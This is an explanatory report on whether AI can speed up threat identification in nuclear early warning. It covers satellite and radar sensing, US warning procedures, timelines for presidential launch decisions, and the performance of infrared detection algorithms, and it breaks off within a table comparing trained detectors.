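# Machine-speed threat identification in nuclear early warning, and why it may be infeasible

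## How nuclear early warning works

Nuclear early warning systems detect missiles in flight and report them to the people who decide on a response. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn its nuclear forces and give them orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the American NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

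The central task in early warning is threat identification, which means determining whether a detected event is a missile, what type it is, where it is heading and whether it is part of an attack. Computers already do part of this at machine speed, meaning in seconds or less and without human involvement. The United States now plans to add newer forms of AI to its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. There is little time for threat identification because an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner.

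### What the sensors observe

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, then coasts through space until its warheads fall back into the atmosphere. Different sensors cover different parts of that flight.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust plume while its engines burn, so they usually give the first sign of a launch. The plume shows where and when the missile was launched and, as it moves, its rough direction. If two satellites view the plume from different angles, a computer can calculate its position in three dimensions. Once the engines stop, the missile is much harder to see in infrared. The current American satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) and its predecessor, the Defense Support Program.

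Ground radars send out radio pulses and time the echoes to measure the position and speed of the object itself, from which a computer can work out its path and where it will land. A radar cannot detect the object until it rises above the radar's horizon, so it reports later than a satellite does. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the American network to three sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which the United States built between 1957 and 1967 to watch the short routes over the Arctic. Radars in Massachusetts and California followed, to detect missiles from submarines off the coasts, and another in North Dakota tracks objects over the Arctic. The radars face mainly north and out to sea. The United States closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays reports that some analysts worry an attacker could use the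 gap, for instance with a weapon like the one China tested in 2021, which can travel partway around the Earth in orbit before coming down.

Satellites detect heat, and radars detect radio echoes. Either can be fooled, but the same thing seldom fools both, because heat and radio echoes have different causes. The United States therefore looks for reports of an attack from both, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

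Nuclear-detonation sensors detect the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion. The United States carries them mainly on its GPS satellites. They can confirm that a nuclear weapon has gone off and where, but they can't help identify an incoming missile. This confirmation is the most important evidence for a government that intends to wait for proof before responding. Hays finds that the modernisation of these sensors has lagged behind that of the other satellites.

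### From a signal to a warning

Much of what outsiders know about the American procedure comes from Strategic Instruction (SI) 534-16, "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations", where NUDET stands for nuclear detonation. US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, issued the instruction in September 2011 and released the 111 pages, partly redacted, to the Nautilus Institute in November 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Peter Hayes, published a close reading in July 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*. Hayes (2026) acknowledges that a later version may have replaced the instruction and that much of the equipment may have changed, but argues that the basic design still holds.

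The instruction divides warning into three roles.

- **Detection** means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise, such as the aurora, solar glare and interference, and from the satellites already known to be in orbit.
- **Discrimination** means analysing the event, by features such as its location and the direction of flight, to separate what threatens the United States, its forces or its allies from what does not. (Missile-defence engineers use the same word for telling warheads from decoys, which is a different problem.)
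- **Notification** means sending the result to command centres, from computer to computer or by voice, with the who, what, when and where that a decision requires.

Most events that pass through this chain are real launches with harmless purposes. The instruction has categories for space launches, research rockets and scheduled tests, so that crews can set them aside. Hayes says that crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the satellite data comes in, see between six and twenty missiles in an uneventful shift. In a regional war, hundreds can be fired in a day.

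According to SI 534-16, each role trades the ability to do the job against the rate of anomalous reports, and commanders can adjust the balance but can never eliminate the anomalies. A crew that accepts fainter signals will catch more real launches but also report more glare. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (reports of an attack when there is none) but increases the risk of a missed attack, meaning one that is reported too late to act on or not at all.

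Strategic Command sets that balance differently for short-range and long-range missiles. Short-range missiles aimed at American forces abroad arrive so quickly that regional commanders want the fastest possible report and accept, in the instruction's words, "the increased likelihood of false event reports". For long-range missiles aimed at North America, the instruction calls for warning that is timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Hayes finds the insistence on "unambiguous" information misleading, since real information about an attack would normally be degraded. It is also hard to reconcile with the admission that anomalous reports will always occur. The two kinds of warning share satellites and a control station, so a fault in one can affect the other.

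The warning goes to the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior regional commanders, the Canadian government and a British space operations centre, but it has to be assessed first. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, assesses attacks on North America. Strategic Command assesses attacks on American spacecraft and stands in for any other command that cannot do its part.

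Some of these responsibilities have moved since 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US Space Command separated from Strategic Command in 2018. In October 2025, Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the head of Space Command manages the sensors worldwide, while Strategic Command remains responsible for assessing missile threats (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*).

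### Two meanings of warning

Specialists distinguish tactical warning from strategic warning. Tactical warning is the detection of missiles already in flight, which leaves minutes to respond. Strategic warning is based on signs that an attack is coming, such as an intercepted order or submarines leaving port in unusual numbers. It usually comes from intelligence agencies and may arrive hours or days ahead.

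The term "strategic warning" can be misleading. SI 534-16 defines it as notice that hostilities may be imminent, received minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand. Hayes and one of his reviewers, Herb Lin, object that this definition combines two things that happen on quite different timescales. Saltini and colleagues also count satellites and radars as strategic warning, because the missiles these sensors detect are "strategic" ones. The difference in timescale matters for any claim about AI. A program that searches weeks of intelligence for signs of preparation can be slow, and analysts can debate its answer for an afternoon. Most of the difficulty with machine-speed identification is in identifying missiles in flight, which leaves no time for either.

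Strategic warning still affects how people interpret tactical warning. They are more likely to read a lone plume over the Pacific as an attack after a week of threats and troop movements than in a quiet month, even if the sensor data are identical.

### Why speed matters

Speed matters most to a state that keeps the option of launch on warning, or firing nuclear missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The United States keeps this option. Its ICBMs are in silos at locations an enemy knows, so an attack could destroy them before they launch. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he opposed lowering the alert level of these missiles, which he called the most responsive part of the nuclear force. He argued that they raise the threshold for attacking the United States.

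For a leader with this option, decision time matters most. This is the minutes between a usable warning and the last moment at which an order can still take effect before impact. Time spent identifying a threat shortens decision time. If the warning centre takes two more minutes to confirm what it has seen, the president has two fewer to think, but reporting earlier means relying on weaker evidence. A machine that did the same work in a second would ease this conflict, which is the main argument for AI in early warning.

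The alternative policy is retaliation after impact, in which a state waits for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack, then retaliates with its surviving forces, typically submarines at sea. Such a state needs early warning less but can still use it. SI 534-16 lists the survival of forces among the decisions that warning supports. Bombers can take off and leaders can move to safety after a warning, and both can return if it proves false.

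### The American, Russian and Chinese networks

The United States and Russia both run large systems that date from the Cold War, and Saltini and colleagues note that both must replace ageing parts without ever switching the whole system off. The American replacement is well under way. SBIRS depends on a few large satellites in high orbit, which General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". Hays describes a shift to many more satellites spread over several orbits, with new ground software to combine their data. Russia also pairs infrared satellites with a ring of large radars near its borders. Its last Soviet-era warning satellites failed in the mid-2010s, and it began launching a new series in 2015. China started later, and has put its own infrared satellites into orbit and built large radars. Saltini and colleagues consider its simpler NC3 easier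 to equip with current technology because there is less old hardware to work around, which matters as China moves towards a launch-on-warning option. Neither Russia nor China has published a counterpart to SI 534-16. Outsiders can count launches and photograph radar sites, but they know far less about how reliably either network now performs or what its crews do when an alarm sounds.

### What is automated already

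Early warning systems have used computers for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the present systems as rule-based, meaning that they use fixed rules written by people to identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, and operators then check the result. Planners have preferred such programs because the same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace how. The machine-learning systems now on offer derive their own rules from examples, and engineers may not be able to trace how they produce an output. NORAD already uses a tool named Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, where operators previously had to look at separate systems.

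People are still involved at the points where a report becomes a warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing systems semi-automated for this reason. In the units that warn forces abroad, for example, SI 534-16 requires an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. The site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis or war.

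American officials have become more open about adding AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the government's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention it. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", with a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing" the decision, the promise also covers early warning, which many similar pledges leave out. The 2024 joint American and Chinese statement, cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), covers only the authority to launch. But Cotton did not specify what the person in the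 loop must be able to check, or in how many seconds.

Congress took a similar position in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. Correll succeeded Cotton in December 2025, and work on the technology has continued. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss.

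### Three tests

Whether a machine should be trusted with threat identification depends on three questions.

1. **Is it fast enough?** Its answer has to arrive early enough to give leaders decision time that they would not otherwise have. A program that saves seconds in a step where the delay comes from waiting for a missile to rise above the horizon changes little.
2. **Is it accurate enough?** It has to keep both false alarms and missed attacks rare, in a setting where nearly every launch is harmless and a single error could start a nuclear war or leave a country unable to answer one.
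3. **Can anyone show its accuracy before relying on it?** No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one against which to test a system.

Machine-speed threat identification is infeasible if the system is too slow or too inaccurate, or if it gives a president no good grounds for believing it. Better sensors or faster links might fix slowness, and more data might fix some kinds of inaccuracy. The third problem could remain even if the system were accurate.

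## Where the minutes go and how many a computer can save

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, but a president who wanted to launch on warning would have only a few of those minutes to decide. Detecting the missile, assessing the report, getting people on the line and carrying out the order take up the rest. A faster computer can shorten only some of these steps.

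### An attack with intercontinental missiles

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline. Blair, a former missile launch officer, counted the minutes from the launch of Russian ICBMs.

Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plumes after about a minute and immediately pass the data to the warning centres. By minute 4, crews at NORAD and Strategic Command must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about minute 9. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly how many Russian civilians each response would kill. The ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15,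 when the president is already deliberating. Blair allows the president until minute 17 to decide.

Carrying out the order takes longer than making the decision. The president uses a code to prove their identity to the Pentagon's war room, and by minute 20 staff there have sent an order about half the length of a tweet. Missile crews authenticate it, set the targets and unlock the missiles by minute 22. The ICBMs then leave their silos over five minutes, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. The first ICBMs therefore leave about five minutes after the decision and the last about ten minutes after it. A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's (2019) online collection on launch on warning gives a time within that range, with Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president decided.

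This deadline applies only to missiles in silos. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first warheads have landed.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair's timeline leaves seven minutes after the briefing. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that analysts expect the president to have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* also gives fewer than ten minutes for the decision, after a briefing that might last less than one minute. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, gives the highest figure, potentially less than 20 minutes, counted from the detection of the launch.

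Lewis and Blair disagree partly because they start counting at different points. Lewis first subtracts the time it takes to establish that the attack is real. Blair's seven minutes may begin before the radars have confirmed anything. If the radar report came at minute 15, a president who insisted on waiting for it would have two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's figure.

### An attack from a submarine nearby

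A submarine can shorten its missile's flight by moving closer to the target. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* puts the flight time from a forward-deployed submarine at 15 minutes. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, Podvig (1994) estimates that satellites can give 15 to 20 minutes' warning of a submarine missile on a standard trajectory, compared with about 30 minutes for an ICBM.

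The table compares the two attacks. The ICBM column follows Blair. The submarine column assumes that the same people follow the same procedure at the same pace, and that the president decides as soon as the briefing ends.

| Step | ICBM from Russia (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile with a 15-minute flight | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition | 0 | 0 | Physics |
| First infrared detection | 1 | 1 | Physics |
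| Crews assess the report | 1–4 | 1–4 | Computing and people |
| Engine burnout | 4–7 | After a few minutes | Physics |
| President and advisers join a conference | 4–9 | 4–9 | People |
| Briefing | 9–10 | 9–10 | People |
| First radar sighting | 10–15 | 5 or later | Physics |
| Decision | 10–17 | 10, with no time to deliberate | People |
| War room sends the order | 17–20 | 10–13 | People and computing |
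| Crews prepare the missiles | 20–22 | 13–15 | People |
| ICBMs leave their silos | 22–27 | 15–20 | Physics |
| First warheads land | 27–30 | 15 | Physics |

If warheads reached the silos as quickly as they could reach a coastal city, the first American ICBMs would launch just as the warheads arrived, even with an instant decision. The silos are well inland, so the incoming missiles would fly for longer, which leaves a little more time.

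A missile can also arrive sooner by flying lower and flatter than usual, on a depressed trajectory. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and former Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away this way. The flight would last about as long as it takes to launch an ICBM or get a bomber clear of its base. Attacking hardened targets such as silos would require a warhead that can manoeuvre. The CIA (1982) had found no evidence of a Soviet programme to develop a depressed-trajectory capability, and it thought that the missiles, the submarines' fire-control systems and the warheads would all need modification or redesign. Gronlund and Wright and the CIA disagreed about how much work the attacker would have to do, but both accepted that a flatter path would cut the warning time.

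Russia has less time than the United States. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, estimates that its radars would give seven or eight minutes' warning of an American submarine missile. He also adds up the steps Russia could not avoid if it wanted to launch its own silo missiles first:

- one minute for the attacking missiles to rise above the radar horizon
- one minute for the radars to detect and track them and estimate their number and direction
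- one to three minutes for a conference of military and civilian leaders
- two to four minutes to send and authenticate the order
- one to three minutes for the crews' launch procedure
- one minute for the missiles to get clear of their silos.

The total is 7 to 13 minutes. His warning time therefore leaves at most about a minute for deliberation if everything goes quickly, and none otherwise.

Postol assumes that Russia can't rely on its satellites, which would otherwise give warning several minutes earlier. However, *Early warning*, a reference page on the Russian network, describes four satellites as probably enough to cover all the likely launch areas continuously, although reliable detection would probably require ten.

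### Why radar is late

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything that is far away and low. Imagine a line from the radar that just grazes the ground and continues to the missile. It meets the Earth's radius at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the greatest distance at which the radar can detect the missile:

d = √((R + h)² − R²)

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and h is the missile's height. (Real beams bend slightly with the atmosphere, which adds a little range.)

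Podvig gives 200 to 300 km as the typical height at which an ICBM's engines stop. At 200 km, the formula gives a radar detection range of about 1,600 km. A Russian ICBM is usually much further than that from any American radar when its engines stop, so the radars cannot yet detect it, and the satellites no longer have a bright plume to track. Once the missile has climbed to 1,000 km, a radar can detect it from about 3,700 km away. At roughly 6 km a second, the missile covers that distance in about ten minutes, which is also Podvig's figure for the warning that a radar on the defender's own territory gives of an ICBM.

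The American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain are closer to the missiles' path. According to Podvig, they can give up to 20 minutes' warning, which is consistent with Blair's figure of minute 10 for the earliest sighting. The Soviet Union could not put radars outside its own territory.

Software can help a radar distinguish a faint echo from noise or calculate an object's path from fewer echoes, but it can't make the radar detect an object that is still below the horizon. Detecting the object earlier requires moving the radar or putting a sensor higher up.

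### Gliders and cruise missiles

Hypersonic glide vehicles make the horizon problem worse. They launch on rockets, so infrared satellites can detect the launch as usual. But they then descend and glide through the upper atmosphere, far below the path of an ordinary warhead, and they can turn on the way. For a glider at a height of 50 km, the formula gives a radar range of about 800 km. A glider travelling at 5 km a second would cover that in under three minutes.

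A cruise missile flies lower still. At 100 metres it comes above the horizon only 36 km away, and even at the speed of an airliner it would arrive about two and a half minutes later. It also has no large rocket plume for a satellite to detect. Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, in which case there would be no warning to speed up. (The heights and speeds in these two examples are round numbers chosen for illustration.)

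The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied the president's decision time at the request of Congress. Its report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* by Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), found that American radars and satellites were poorly placed to detect and characterise either kind of weapon. JLENS, a programme that raised radars on tethered balloons, had given the United States some ability to do so, but it stopped in 2015. The team thought that detecting and tracking these weapons was still many years away.

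More satellites would help track gliders. The horizon formula also applies looking down from orbit, so a sensor 1,000 km up can cover the surface out to about 3,700 km, and a chain of such satellites could follow a glider by the heat it generates in the air. The United States is already moving to more satellites in several orbits, as Hays described. Software matters more here than in tracking an ordinary ICBM, because it has to match faint detections from one satellite to the next while the target manoeuvres. The gain in time would still come mainly from the position of the sensors. A second infrared satellite doesn't satisfy dual phenomenology, so anyone who insists on that rule must still wait for the radar.

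### The most that instant computing could add

Decision time is what remains of the flight after all the other steps:

decision time = F − (D + I + C + E)

F is the flight time to the first impact, D the time to first detection, I the time to identify the threat, C the time for the conference and briefing, and E the time to carry out the order. If F is based on the earliest impact in Blair's timeline and E allows time for every ICBM to leave its silo, then F − (D + I + C + E) is 27 − (1 + 3 + 6 + 10), or seven minutes.

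If a computer identified the threat instantly and nobody checked its answer, identification time would fall from three minutes to zero. Decision time would rise from seven minutes to ten, an increase of nearly half.

For the submarine missile, the same sum gives 15 − (1 + 3 + 6 + 10) = −5 minutes, and instant identification would still leave the president two minutes short. If only the first ICBMs had to get away, E would be five minutes, and instant identification would raise decision time from zero to three minutes. This is the most favourable case for machine-speed identification, because the president would otherwise have no time to decide.

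Three minutes is an upper limit that no real system would reach. Some of the delay comes from the sensors. Postol notes that the older Defense Support Program satellites scan each spot once every ten seconds. A track of five detections therefore takes 40 seconds to collect, no matter how fast the computer analyses it.

People's work takes up much of the remaining time. Chambers and colleagues describe analysts interpreting the data, estimating the scope of the attack and considering whether the international situation makes an attack plausible. The instruction that Hayes analysed shows how slow the procedures can be, at least for warnings to forces abroad. The unit that detects a launch opens a voice conference, tells everyone to stand by, repeats the call, reads out a report in a fixed format and polls the participants one by one. If a site doesn't answer, the operator announces "Nothing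 Heard" and moves on. Better software would not shorten any of this unless commanders also removed people from the process.

Postol's figures for Russia suggest that computing takes a small share of the time. Detecting, tracking and characterising the incoming missiles by radar takes one minute out of 7 to 13, and part of that minute is spent collecting echoes. The conference, the order, the launch procedure and the escape of Russia's own missiles from their silos together take 5 to 11 minutes.

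The radars also limit how useful the extra minutes are. If identification were instant, the president's briefing could end at minute 7 instead of minute 10, but the radar report would still arrive between minutes 10 and 15. A president who waited for both kinds of sensor to agree would therefore still have two to seven minutes to decide after the report. The three minutes saved would still be useful for finding advisers, moving leaders to safety or getting bombers into the air.

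Chambers and colleagues similarly concluded that in a large attack "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They made an exception for a cruise missile or glider strike on the leadership in Washington. In that case, a few more minutes could let the president escape, and a president who expects to survive is under less pressure to launch at once.

Gathering people takes five minutes, the largest delay before the decision. Blair explains that the Pentagon may first have to find the defense secretary and ask for approval to notify the president, and that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events. A computer can dial their numbers but can't make them available, though preparation might. Chambers and colleagues recommended better intelligence on signs of a coming attack, so that officials could start consulting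 before any launch. AI that searches intelligence for such signs could therefore save more of the president's time than AI that identifies missiles faster, and it would not have to work in seconds.

Automation could also speed up the steps after the decision, but errors there are especially dangerous, and faster transmission would leave less time to stop a mistaken order. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

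### Does AI buy leaders time?

Some analysts argue that because a missile's flight time is fixed, every second a machine saves in processing goes to the person who has to decide. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, wrote that automation, if properly used, could "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes the same case for AI in early warning and adds that leaders could use the time to de-escalate. Higgins also expects faster and more accurate information to leave more time for the decision.

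Hayes thinks missile warning centres probably still have staff, known as "walkers", who go from console to console to reconcile what different screens show. Software that did this work reliably would save a meaningful amount of time.

But Horowitz and colleagues were writing mainly about rule-based automation, and they considered machine learning too immature to operate without human control in nuclear operations. Early warning already runs on rule-based programs, so the present timelines include much of the saving they had in mind. The important question now is how much more time machine learning would save, for instance by recognising a launch from fewer infrared images.

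Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that machine identification might not give leaders any extra time. In a section titled "The Illusion of Buying Time", they give three reasons why people would have to check the machine's answer and why checking would be slow. First, accuracy in tests is measured over many cases, so a high rate doesn't establish that a particular alarm is correct. Second, machine-learning systems can make mistakes that no human observer would make, so their errors are hard to anticipate. Third, it's difficult to find out how such a system arrived at its answer, so a leader who wants reasons will have to wait. Checking could take as much time as the machine saved, or more.

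Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate how long the checks would take, but by the calculation above, instant identification saves at most three minutes. If officers then need three minutes to check the answer, the president gains no time, and if they need four, the president has less time than under the present system. The objection is weaker if the AI runs alongside the existing software and only points out things the crew might miss, but then it doesn't replace the crew's assessment and saves less time.

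Even a real saving might not give the president more time, because an attacker or the defender's own planners can use it up. If an attacker's faster weapons cut the flight time from 30 minutes to 15, the defender loses five times as much time as instant identification could save. Planners can use up the saving by making the procedure faster. Higgins warns that AI could shorten decision timelines as states rush to automate and respond more quickly. General Cotton promised the Senate that AI would "accelerate" decision-making, which is different from giving a president longer to think. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

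Warning centres might also use the saved minutes to wait for more evidence before they wake the president. The president would then have no more time to think than now, and any order would come no earlier. But the warning would be more reliable, and that may be the better use of the time. Chambers and colleagues thought extra warning time had so little value in a large attack that the United States could concentrate instead on preventing false alarms, by protecting the system against cyberattack and keeping several independent sources of information.

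## Detecting a launch and identifying the missile

In a satellite's infrared image, a distant missile launch is a bright spot about a pixel wide. Before a crew can assess it, software has to distinguish the spot from other bright infrared sources, track it from one image to the next, identify the type of rocket, and predict where it will land. Programs with fixed rules already do this work, and researchers are training models that could do parts of it better. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants AI of this kind.

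*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported in October that the United States had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, leaving SBIRS in place until a new network arrives. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the SBIRS scanning sensor revisits each place twice as often as the old satellites did and is three times as sensitive. Postol gives one scan every ten seconds for the old satellites, so SBIRS would scan about once every five seconds.

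### Telling a plume from sunlight, fires and aircraft

By day, satellites have to distinguish a rocket plume from sunlight reflecting off clouds, snow and water. In Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), Geoff Forden, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained that the American satellites do this by observing a narrow band of wavelengths around 2.7 micrometres. Hot water vapour in rocket exhaust shines strongly in this band, while cool water vapour in the lower atmosphere absorbs it. Sunlight in this band that reflects off low cloud crosses the moist air twice, so little of it reaches the satellite. Light from a rocket that has climbed above the moist air loses much less.

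Some sunlight still gets through. Forden assumed that each pixel covers a square 500 metres on a side, so the sensor adds up the sunlight from a quarter of a square kilometre. Tall thunderclouds rise above most of the water vapour and stay bright. Low clouds can also be bright if the sun, the cloud and the satellite nearly line up, because the cloud then reflects like a mirror. In a second post on Arms Control Wonk, Forden pointed to this glint in an SBIRS image of a 2006 satellite launch from California. He suggested that thunderclouds along a storm front near the edge of the Earth's disc could light up one after another and might look like a moving missile. Reflections of this kind led the Soviet system to report about half a dozen American missiles in 1983.

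A common fixed rule for the remaining background is to estimate each pixel's expected brightness from the pixels around it, then flag any pixel that is much brighter than that estimate. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such filters perform well over uniform backgrounds but struggle over cluttered ones. Cloud edges are a typical problem because brightness changes sharply there even when there is no rocket.

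Fires are easier to rule out because a wildfire stays in place and can burn for hours. Civil satellites that look for fires also have to deal with sun glint, so their programs compare each hot spot with its surroundings, then apply fixed rules to discard glint and hot ground. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) presents a trained model as an alternative. It takes up less than a megabyte, which is small enough to run on the satellite.

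Most aircraft are too dim to be mistaken for missiles. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models an infrared sensor in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator. An ICBM's plume is 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's noise. The SR-71, a spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound, is 7.8 times as strong as the noise, and a civilian jet is weaker than the noise. Real satellites do detect the afterburners of some military jets. Hayes mentions that the early American satellites picked up Soviet Backfire bombers, and that the United States set up a special project to use the data. But a rocket climbs and accelerates, while a cruising jet flies roughly level at a steady speed.

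The model leaves out clouds, but the margin for an ICBM is so large that seeing the plume is unlikely to be the main difficulty. It is harder to detect rockets much dimmer than an ICBM and to rule out bright objects that aren't rockets.

### Choosing a threshold

Whether it uses fixed rules or a trained model, a detection program gives each pixel a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. The table shows the effects of that choice for a dim plume five times as strong as the noise. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that each frame has a million pixels.

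| Threshold (multiples of the noise) | False detections per frame | Chance of detecting the dim plume in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 100 | 90% |
| 4.3 | 10 | 77% |
| 4.8 | 1 | 60% |
| 5.6 | 0.01 | 27% |

Raising the threshold from 4.8 to 5.6 cuts false detections to one in a hundred frames, but the chance of detecting the plume in any one frame falls by more than half. The ICBM in the model above is almost certain to be detected at every threshold in the table.

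A better detector separates plumes from background more cleanly, so it can reduce both false alarms and missed launches. Its operators still have to choose a threshold, so the potential for anomalous reports, as SI 534-16 states, "can never be eliminated".

### Linking frames into a track

A sensor that captures a one-megapixel frame every second, with one false detection per million pixels, produces 86,400 false detections a day. No crew could check that many, so the software looks for detections that move like a rocket.

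A tracking algorithm starts from a detection in one frame and searches a small area around the same place in the next. If it finds another detection, it calculates a speed and direction from the two points and predicts where the third should be. A real plume keeps producing detections along a smooth path, while random noise appears somewhere different each time.

The gain is easy to estimate. Let p be the chance of a false detection in any one pixel, g the number of pixels the program searches in the next frame, and n the number of consecutive frames in which it requires a detection. Since there is one false detection per frame on average,

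false tracks per day = 86,400 × (g × p)ⁿ⁻¹

With Forden's 500-metre pixels, a missile moving at up to 1 km a second crosses at most two pixels between frames, so a search area of 5 by 5 pixels is large enough, and g is 25.

| Consecutive frames required | False tracks from random noise | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,400 a day | None |
| 2 | About 2 a day | 1 second |
| 3 | About 1 every 50 years | 2 seconds |

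If the sensor revisits each place only every five seconds, the third look comes ten seconds after the first. Requiring a detection in every frame also makes the program more likely to miss a real missile. If it has a 95% chance of detecting the missile in each frame, it has only an 86% chance of detecting it in three frames in a row. Accepting any three detections out of five raises this to 99.9%, but it can take two seconds longer and lets through more false tracks.

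The calculation also assumes that false detections in successive frames are independent, but those caused by glint are not, because a sunlit cloud is still there a second later. Suppose that 86 of the day's 86,400 false detections come from new patches of glint, and that each patch has a 90% chance of lasting into the next frame. After three frames, about 70 of the 86 would remain. To get below one a day, the program would have to wait 43 seconds, about a quarter of the three minutes that crews now have for their assessment.

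Software can safely discard a bright patch that doesn't move only after watching it for some time, because a rocket early in its climb may also barely move across the image if the satellite is nearly overhead.

A second satellite is a better remedy. The sun and a cloud seldom line up with two satellites at once, so glint in one satellite's image is usually missing from the other's. Forden thought that eliminating false alarms this way might be even more important than tracking missiles in three dimensions. He guessed that SBIRS took at least one image a second, but advised against relying too much on that speed. SI 534-16 reflects the same preference. Hayes reports that it rates satellite coverage of a region abroad green, the top rating, only if two satellites can view the whole area.

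### How well trained models perform

Much of the published research on trained detectors comes from universities. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 1,000 papers on finding targets a few pixels wide, at least 70% of them from Chinese laboratories. More than half of the methods it catalogues use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Bouwmans and colleagues concluded that no algorithm yet handles all the main difficulties at once, and that the field lacks a single large, realistic set of test images.

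Researchers usually report a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the program finds, commonly to within three pixels. The false-alarm rate is the total area of the false targets divided by the total area of the images, so it measures false pixels rather than false objects. Pang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) that this can understate the number of small false targets.

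Three recent papers show how much the results vary.

Huang and colleagues built a network that processes several frames together and can use later frames to correct errors in earlier ones. They tested it on IRSatVideo-LEO, a collection of 91,022 images that combine real satellite pictures with simulated satellite motion, and NUDT-MIRSDT, a collection of 12,000 images based on real infrared scenes with added noise. *Temporal-Emerged Prompting for Segment Anything in Multiframe Infrared Small Target Detection* (Xing, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general-purpose program for outlining objects in images so that it looks for spots that move differently from the background. It also uses NUDT-MIRSDT, along with TSIRMT, a harder collection with moving backgrounds. Pang and colleagues retrained 14 existing single-image networks and tested each on images from collections it had not trained on.

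| Method and test images | Targets detected | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed filter, IRSatVideo-LEO | 27% | 3.3 |
| Best hand-designed method using several frames, IRSatVideo-LEO | 78% | 1.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network, IRSatVideo-LEO | 95% | 0.55 |
| Best single-frame network in the same study, NUDT-MIRSDT | 61% | 510 |
| Huang and colleagues' network, NUDT-MIRSDT | 97% | 14 |
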